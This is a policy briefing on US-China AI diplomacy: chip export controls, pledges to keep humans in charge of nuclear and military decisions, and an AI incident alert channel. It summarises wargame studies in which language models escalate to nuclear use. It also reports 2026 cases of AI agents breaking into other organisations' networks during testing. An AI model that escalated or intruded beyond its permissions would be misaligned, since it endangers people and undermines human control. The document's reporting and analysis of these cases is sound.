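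Bessent confirmed after the Shenzhen meeting that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He attributed weak sales to a "paucity of orders" from companies while China builds its own chips, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His explanation is accurate but omits the role of Chinese customs officers in limiting imports. Chinese companies would probably order many more H200s if their government let them, so the low sales are evidence of Beijing's industrial policy rather than weak demand.

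Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### What the controls have done to Chinese labs

Chinese developers have kept producing strong models under the controls. DeepSeek, for example, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. Earlier that year, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

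Recent evidence suggests the shortage still matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This is a forecast, and a company that wants the rule softened has a reason to overstate the harm. But it fits with what Liang said and with the effort Chinese companies have put into renting chips abroad.

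China can partly get around the controls by making its own chips. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold China at around 14 nanometres. Smaller figures mean denser and usually faster chips. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are still "probably many years behind". He has a political interest in saying so, but Nvidia would probably not have found Chinese buyers for its H20 chip if Huawei could already supply everyone.

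CSIS measures the American lead in frontier models in months. A lead that short doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though critics sometimes treat it as proof, because no one knows how long the lead would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chips they wanted since 2022.

### The defence bill

Congress may soon take some of the decision away from Trump. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

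The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, until about mid-2028. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to combat smuggling. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop sales of several critical tools. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House passed a separate remote-access bill in 2024, but the Senate let it lapse, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A revised version later passed the House despite objections from industry and foreign governments.

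A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, but its position is weaker now. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties turned against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American officials allege that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips. Huang told Congress that he had shared nothing sensitive, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

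Trump could veto the bill, but it also contains military spending he wants. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign it with almost anything in it, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for safe AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. The bill's text came out five days later and included all three measures.

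If the bill becomes law as drafted, Trump won't be able to offer Xi Blackwell chips in Miami or for a long time afterwards. He could still approve more H200s and license rented computing power.

### Why officials left chips out of the AI talks

China has asked for relief from export controls since before the Geneva talks, so the silence on the subject in 2026 needs explaining. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the omission in May partly to Beijing, which felt less urgency as it pushed for self-sufficiency. By September, Xi had even less reason to spend his time in Washington asking for chips, because his own customs service was turning them back.

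The US administration had no settled position to present. Bessent had publicly differed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although by November he was playing down the disagreement. Congress was also an obstacle. In July lawmakers had moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Any concession in September would have given the bill's supporters another argument.

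Both governments had also been through the Geneva talks, and leaving chips out made it easier to agree on the dialogue and the alert channel.

China still cares about the controls, however. Permission to buy a second-tier chip is a small part of what it wants. It also wants manufacturing equipment, access to better chips and an end to the blacklisting of its companies. The day after Washington published the remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

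### Rare earths and what else China can offer

China's most obvious countermeasure would be to restrict rare earth exports. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and makers of motors, missiles and electronics have few other suppliers. Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths on 9 October 2025 and suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in Busan three weeks later.

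In return, Washington suspended one of its own export controls, the Affiliates Rule, for one year from 10 November, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The rule, issued on 29 September 2025, had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they held at least half the shares. Beijing's concessions went beyond the October measures. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that it also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, effectively removing some controls that dated from 2023.

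The Busan deal shows that the two governments can trade export controls, and its terms help explain how. Each government suspended rules that it could bring back at short notice. American manufacturers would know within weeks if the minerals stopped arriving, and Chinese companies would know just as quickly if the Affiliates Rule returned.

The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen meeting. A delegation should establish which measures each side now has in force before it discusses chips in Miami, because a dispute over minerals would quickly crowd out the AI items.

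Threatening to cut off rare earths works better for deterring new American controls than for removing old ones, though it did not stop the remote-access rule. Each cut-off also encourages other countries to open mines and refineries, much as American controls have encouraged China to build its own chips. Beijing will therefore want to save cut-offs for something that matters more than a few hundred thousand H200s.

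China could also offer to let the H200s through customs, but that would undermine its own chipmakers and mainly benefit Nvidia. It could promise to leave American chip companies alone, as it did in Busan. Or it could make commitments on AI safety, such as testing models before release, the exchange people usually have in mind when they propose to trade chips.

### What 100,000 H200s would add

The size of the American concession is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that Washington approves, and Beijing admits, 100,000 H200s.

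Together, the 100,000 chips would have a TPP of about 1.6 billion, some 130 times the limit for rented computing power. At full speed they could do about 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs usually achieve less than half of the theoretical maximum, so this estimate assumes 40%. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would then do about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report a training run. A company with all 100,000 chips in one place could train a very large model, but ten companies with 10,000 each could do so only by pooling them.

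The effect on the balance between the two countries is smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold worldwide equaled more than 15 million H100s. (The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 but has less memory.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), written with Epoch AI, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%. Those shares of 15 million H100s would be about 11.25 million for the United States and 2.25 million for China.

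| H200s delivered | Increase in China's stock | American stock as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 750,000 (all that Washington has cleared) | 33% | 3.8 |

These figures are rough because the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and both countries have added many chips since. If China's stock at the time was half as large as estimated, 100,000 H200s would have added 9% to it and the full 750,000 about two-thirds. Either way, one batch of 100,000 would not change who is ahead, but the full quantity would matter a lot. An official considering a proposal to "allow some H200s" should therefore first ask how many.

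### Never trade the controls

Many in Congress think that Washington should never offer the controls in a negotiation. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the United States cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Chinese labs say they lack computing power, and if they got it, an American lead of some months could disappear. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

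A counterargument is that the controls are losing value. China got around the connection limit, bought chips through subsidiaries, rented them abroad and learned to make better ones than the rules were supposed to allow. If Huawei will match the H200 in a few years anyway, Washington should get something in return for allowing sales while China still wants the chips.

For now, the evidence suggests that the controls still have value, which weakens that argument. Moonshot's forecast implies that access to Nvidia chips is still worth months of development time. The subsidiary and rental gaps were in American rules, and Washington has moved to close both. But "never negotiate" does not describe American policy well, because Washington did trade the Affiliates Rule. A more defensible position would be that Washington can suspend paperwork and blacklists in exchange for a comparable Chinese suspension,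 but should not offer chips as a concession.

### Trade them for safety commitments

Supporters of a chips-for-safety trade can point to the Geneva talks, where Washington offered nothing China wanted and the two sides met only once. They can argue that chips would give Beijing a reason to keep talking and to accept commitments it might otherwise refuse.

Trading chips for a Chinese promise is risky because China could break the promise after the chips arrive. If Washington shipped 100,000 H200s in return for a Chinese rule that developers must test whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, Chinese regulators could quietly stop enforcing the rule six months later. Washington might not find out. If it did, it could cancel the next shipment, but the 100,000 chips already delivered would keep working for years.

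Delivery in instalments would reduce this risk. If Washington released 10,000 chips a quarter, checking before each batch that China had kept its side of the deal, it could lose only one batch to a broken promise. But Beijing would then have to trust Washington to keep delivering, after watching it stop, allow and tax sales of the H20 within five months. Every quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs would put both the next batch and the testing in doubt.

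Rented computing power would be easier to take back than chips sold to China, because the hardware would stay outside the country. Washington could license an American-owned data centre in Malaysia to serve particular Chinese companies, and withdraw the licence if Beijing broke the agreement. But the companies would keep any models they had already trained. The data centre's operator would also need to know what they were using the machines for, which they would dislike.

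Rented access to chips is also the only offer that might be worth something to both sides. Beijing has been turning H200s away, so Washington would gain very little by offering more licences for them. Beijing would probably prefer Blackwell chips, but Congress is about to forbid their export. Chinese officials also have their own reasons to test models, because they already worry about AI-assisted attacks on their networks. If Washington makes a concession in return for that first safety step, Beijing has a reason to demand another for the next.

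### Sell chips to keep China dependent

Huang and other opponents of the controls would sell chips for commercial reasons, without asking for safety commitments in return. They argue that the controls cut American companies off from a huge market and speed up China's search for replacements. If Chinese engineers keep writing programs for Nvidia's chips, they say, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money for research, and Washington will keep leverage to use later.

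Beijing does not want to depend on American chips. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and blocked the H200 in 2026, in both cases after Washington had agreed to sell. Selling chips to China cannot make it dependent on American suppliers if Beijing limits purchases to what Chinese industry cannot yet replace. Under such limits, China would get the chips it most needs for frontier models and keep the rest of the market for Huawei.

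The commercial stakes have also fallen. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 100,000 H200s would bring in $3 billion. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, with hardly any H200s going to China. American companies would like the Chinese market back, but Nvidia's growth no longer depends on it.

Huang's side has a point that a complete ban gives every Chinese company a reason to switch to domestic chips now, while limited sales of older models might make some of them wait. That is an argument for leaving the H200 policy roughly as it is, with licences available and numbers limited, but not for Trump to offer Xi anything more.

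### What to say in Miami

The American delegation's simplest answer on chips is that licensing is separate from the AI dialogue and that Congress is changing the rules. Both points are true, and neither rules out a later exchange in the trade talks, where each government has already suspended some measures in return for the other doing the same. Chinese officials will probably raise the remote-access rule, since the 17 February deadline will affect companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so Bessent could promise to consider technical objections without conceding anything.

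If Trump wants to give Xi something anyway, his officials should steer him towards a few rental licences with an expiry date. A public promise of Blackwell chips would be much harder to undo, and Congress would probably stop him from keeping it.

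## Keeping humans in charge of military and nuclear decisions

The leaders have gone further on keeping people in charge of weapons than on any other AI item. This pledge is easier than a chip deal because both sides promise the same thing, whereas a chip deal would exchange hardware for a promise. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on one written sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea to major military operations, but they published no text.

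### What the presidents agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

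According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout has no such sentence, so the nuclear commitment is the only one on military AI that appears in both. Four months before agreeing to it, China had ended talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

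The Shenzhen understanding is much less certain. The day after the presidents met on 19 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he worded it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters.

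No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to Voice of America. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That broader wording could cover chatbots as well as missiles.

Bessent's versions do not mean the same thing. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's computer choosing which incoming missile to shoot down first, while "major military actions" would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima text, because an officer who switches on a system in the morning is arguably involved in everything it does that day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. American officials need to find out which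 version Xi thinks he accepted before anyone builds on the agreement in Miami.

### Four decisions that people could keep

A pledge to keep humans in control can cover the use of nuclear weapons, early warning and advice, the start of a major military action, or the choice of individual targets. Each version would restrict the armed forces differently.

**The use of nuclear weapons.** The Lima wording rules out an AI system that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack, compare the options and plan the strike. It may also allow automatic retaliation that a leader switches on in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American attack killed its leaders. Once active, if Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in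 a bunker. If a government replaced those officers with software, it could still claim that a human had made the decision, because a leader had turned the system on beforehand.

**Early warning.** Neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's account covers the information given to the person in charge. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If software had done Petrov's job and passed on the warning, a Soviet leader would still have decided how to respond, but based on false information.

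A pledge could forbid officers to report an attack based only on an AI system's output. AI could still search satellite images if someone checked the results against other evidence. A ban on all AI advice would be unrealistic because Washington is unlikely to give up a tool it has just used in combat. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran to combine data from many sources and recommend possible operations.

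Requiring a human to order **the start of a major military action** is the core of what Bessent described. It would forbid a system that responded to a blockade by firing on ports without a human order. But once a commander ordered the operation, machines could choose the route, the timing and perhaps thousands of targets.

The word "major" is hard to define. Bombing an airfield obviously counts, and shooting down one small drone probably doesn't, although a drone incident near Taiwan could start a war. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity kills no one directly but might be the opening move of an invasion. Negotiators would make more progress by agreeing on a few examples than by looking for a perfect definition.

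**The choice of individual targets.** Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A strict pledge would ban all such weapons. A weaker one might ban only those that target people, or require that an operator be able to recall the weapon. Both kinds of pledge would still allow remotely piloted drones and missiles that home in on a target a person has picked. Bessent's "any military decisions" would cover the choice of individual targets if taken literally, but both governments' own policies make that reading implausible.

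### The two governments' own rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this approval. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment each weapon requires. Since the current administration wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, American officials should confirm that the directive still stands as written before citing it to China.

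Only the US president can order a nuclear strike, and no one else has to agree. American rules on the role of AI are not entirely clear. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to stop an AI system from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congress instead adopted a statement of policy, in the defence act of December 2024, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

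The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the 2024 Lima sentence. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision, which covers at least part of early warning. But a posture review states one administration's policy, and the Trump administration would have to decide whether to make the same promise to China.

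Beijing publishes much less about how its leaders would order a launch. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, controls the nuclear forces, and China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first. That promise limits when China would launch, but it doesn't limit how much of the process China might automate.

China has been more specific about autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones and regulating the rest. It gave five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, no one can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can teach itself new abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. A drone that searched for and attacked tanks by itself would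 then be acceptable as long as its operator could recall it.

The American approach regulates how officials approve a weapon, while the Chinese approach would ban a category that includes almost no weapons. Both leave the two countries free to build autonomous weapons, so a leaders' meeting cannot produce a serious limit on letting weapons choose individual targets.

Their records in larger forums support the same conclusion. The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons several times since 2023. In December 2025 it also passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, urging nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. Outside the UN, governments have held three conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each producing a non-binding text.

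| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
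| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States supported such texts under Biden and stopped under Trump, while China has mostly stayed out of them since 2023. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The US vote against the resolution on nuclear command came only a year after Lima, so it probably reflects distrust of UN rule-making more than a wish to automate launches. Trump might accept a principle in a sentence he and Xi wrote themselves, even if he would not accept it from the General Assembly.

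### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make decisions for countries in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one neutral, one beginning with an invasion and one beginning with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

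"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action that models took in simulated wargames by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. No model showed statistically significant de-escalation over the course of any scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score in the neutral scenario rising from about 10 to 26. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and by Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. All these models are long out of date, but the last result suggests that training can strongly affect how readily a model escalates.

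*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other in a longer and more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

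At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts or shows of force, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

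All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose an already severe action, and one of the random accidents Payne had built into the games escalated it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

Payne's rules gave the models a reason to escalate. Each turn, the side higher on the escalation ladder gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A cautious model would therefore tend to lose to an aggressive one, and the results of earlier turns could show that it was losing. Real leaders fear losing ground, but they also have other things to consider.

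*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, varying the country making the decision and some of the wording. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

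The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks because the studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players deciding each turn. If each of those roughly 31 decisions had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and how each side reacted to the other.

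For a government, the most useful finding may be that the models' answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers, averaged across models) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, so it is not necessarily bias.

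None of these experiments tested a real command system, which would include radar operators, officers who could refuse an order, and a president who had to live with the result. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data on language models rather than on how humans behave in a crisis. They suspect the models escalate partly because they learned from books about threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons.

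The experiments support keeping nuclear decisions away from language models, but hardly anyone proposes letting models make those decisions. The results are more relevant to AI advice, which the Lima sentence does not restrict. An officer who asks a model once and receives a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation. It is still unclear how often such advice would change what the officer does. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing people and models together, which would answer that question, and the answer matters more to a military than how two models play each other.

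### Whether the pledge is worth having

Critics can fairly point out that the nuclear pledge requires neither government to give anything up, since neither has announced a plan to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already said in some form that humans will stay in control. A delegation should not offer a real concession in exchange for a pledge the other side would make anyway.

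But plans change, and the idea of automatic retaliation has had supporters in the West as well as in Moscow. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued publicly that the United States needed its own "dead hand" because new missiles left the president too little time. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to decide, which would make automation more tempting. Both sides would give up little by making the pledge now, which is a reason to do it. If either military later asks for an automatic system, officials who oppose it will be able to cite their own president's words.

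Human control would be harder to verify for drones than for nuclear retaliation. A secret system for automatic nuclear retaliation cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so there is less to gain from cheating. But such a system can still reassure the government that owns it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Cheating with drones would be easier and more useful. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no difference.

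The two militaries could still build some confidence by explaining to each other which people handle a nuclear order and what each must do, without revealing codes or locations. But they may have no forum for that discussion. Trump said after his Beijing visit in May 2026 that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response, but Davenport notes that Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. Finance and trade officials run the AI dialogue, and they are poorly placed to discuss launch procedures. If the presidents want more than a one-sentence statement, they will have to ask their defence ministries to meet.

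Combat speed is a good reason to reject a broad pledge. If a promise covering "any military decisions" banned a ship's automatic missile defences, both navies would ignore it, which would damage the rest of the agreement. But there is plenty of time for a human to order the start of a major operation, because troops, ships and aircraft usually need days or weeks to prepare.

A president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond before incoming missiles arrive. Automation would save some of that time, but neither country needs it to retaliate, because both have missile submarines at sea that could respond hours or days later. A leader who doubts a warning can therefore wait, and being able to wait is worth more than a faster launch.

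The most serious weakness is that a person may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that commanders could rely on AI advice and carry it out "with minimal deliberation", which would leave the AI in charge in practice. Something like this may already have happened in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army replied that analysts had to examine each target independently.

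Neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's version addresses this risk. Armed forces can reduce it by making staff write their own assessment before they see the AI system's, by running the system several times and showing where its answers differ, and by not punishing officers who reject its advice. Two presidents can't write these internal procedures in Miami, but they can agree on a sentence that requires the human decision-maker to do more than sign off.

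### A stricter sentence

A stricter text could read:

> Each side will ensure that a person orders each use of nuclear weapons and the start of each major military operation, after examining the current evidence and not just an AI system's recommendation.

"Will ensure" commits the governments to act, whereas in Lima the leaders affirmed a need. "Gives the order for each use" rules out automatic retaliation that a leader approved in advance, and the requirement to examine current evidence makes it harder to approve a machine's proposal without reading it. The sentence allows both sides to use AI in warning systems, planning and missile defence. It also does not restrict autonomous weapons once a person has ordered the operation. This is a real gap, but neither government is ready to close it.

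American lawyers may object to any text that tells a president what to read before giving an order. They could accept "has considered" instead of "has examined" without losing much. Chinese officials may resist "major military operation" if they think it could apply to action against Taiwan, which Beijing regards as an internal matter. The sentence would only require a person to order such action, not forbid it, but that may not satisfy them.

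If the second half causes trouble, the presidents should keep the nuclear half and leave the rest to their defence ministries. A written nuclear commitment with Trump's name on it would be more useful than a wider understanding known mainly from a television interview. At a minimum, they should repeat the Lima sentence unchanged in both readouts, because a weaker version would raise doubts about a promise that has so far caused no dispute.

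## Setting up an alert channel for AI incidents

Keeping people in charge of military decisions helps less if those people mistake an accident for an attack. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, at least two of them got into other organisations' computers while their developer was still testing what they could do. If an agent in one country broke into a network in the other, the victim's government would see much the same evidence as in a deliberate attack. The alert channel is meant to let the government that knows what happened tell the other government before the latter reacts.

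### From proposal to promise

Bessent proposed the alert channel to the Chinese delegation in New York on 20 September 2026. He told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", Sedensky reports, while Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The Americans had kept chip controls out of the proposal, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

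Beijing accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Greer confused matters slightly by telling reporters there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two governments' written texts match, and they are better evidence than his remark.

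The scope of the promise has shifted since then. Bessent first spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The White House's September fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out. In November, according to Newsroom America, Bessent described prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models. The difference matters if, say, a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank. That could affect national security, but Beijing might not know about it.

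EconoTimes reported that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. The AI outcome Bessent brought back from Shenzhen concerned military decisions, according to Reuters, and by early December the questions about the channel had still not been answered publicly.

Christopher LaRoche argues that these gaps are dangerous. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, he wrote that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If he is right, the rules for using the channel will be harder to settle than the equipment, and officials should spend most of their time on them.

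### What counts as an incident

Officials could define a reportable incident by seemingly objective measures of damage, such as deaths or financial losses above a fixed amount. But nobody knows the damage in the first few hours, when an alert would help most.

A list of events would be easier for a duty officer to apply. It might include a developer losing control of an agent, a thief copying a dangerous model, or an AI system disrupting a hospital or a power grid. But a list drawn up in 2026 will probably miss something that happens in 2027.

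The officer could also ask whether the other government, seeing only its own half of the evidence, would suspect a deliberate attack. This question fits Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings between the two countries. Answering it takes judgment, so the best rule is probably the question with a short list of examples.

Recent cases are a good way to test a definition. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. A rule based on damage would not have required an alert. But if the model had entered a Chinese government health system, Beijing would certainly have wanted to know quickly.

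Neither government will report its own spying or planned cyberattacks, so the text should cover only events that the reporting government did not intend.

### Who sends and who answers

The presidents are too busy to handle the first warning of an AI incident, and a call between them would turn a company's mistake into a political event. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other, but because of the time difference, one is usually asleep while the other is at work. Defence ministries have officers on duty overnight, but a message from them could make a civilian accident look military. Each country's computer emergency team would understand the problem but might struggle to reach a leader in time.

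Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up nuclear risk reduction centres. Their staff exchange notifications, such as notice of missile tests, at any hour. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests using the centres as a template while correcting for their limits. The duty officers only have to get each message to the people who decide what it means.

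The American centre, in the State Department, is still running and could handle AI alerts, with engineers on call from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. In China, the Foreign Ministry could run the desk with the internet regulator, which supported the ministry at the Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs. Both desks need diplomats and engineers, because a mismatch like the one in Geneva would waste hours during an overnight alert.

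Al-Sayed explains that the old centres report on things governments do themselves, a limit that matters more for AI because private companies build frontier models. American regulation is light, and some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported them. She calls such a channel pointless unless the companies are regulated. That goes a little too far, since companies did report incidents, but a government cannot send an alert about an incident it does not know about.

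Trump is unlikely to support a new law. An easier option would be a voluntary agreement in which the few American companies that build frontier models promise to phone the desk as soon as they lose control of an agent. China's government can order its companies to do so.

### How fast

If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). But a call on the telephone line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a Logogram newsletter post by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

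A message sent on the first suspicion will often be wrong, but waiting to confirm the facts will probably make it late. Sending two messages would be better: a short warning, marked as provisional, within an hour of the desk learning of the incident, and a fuller report within a day.

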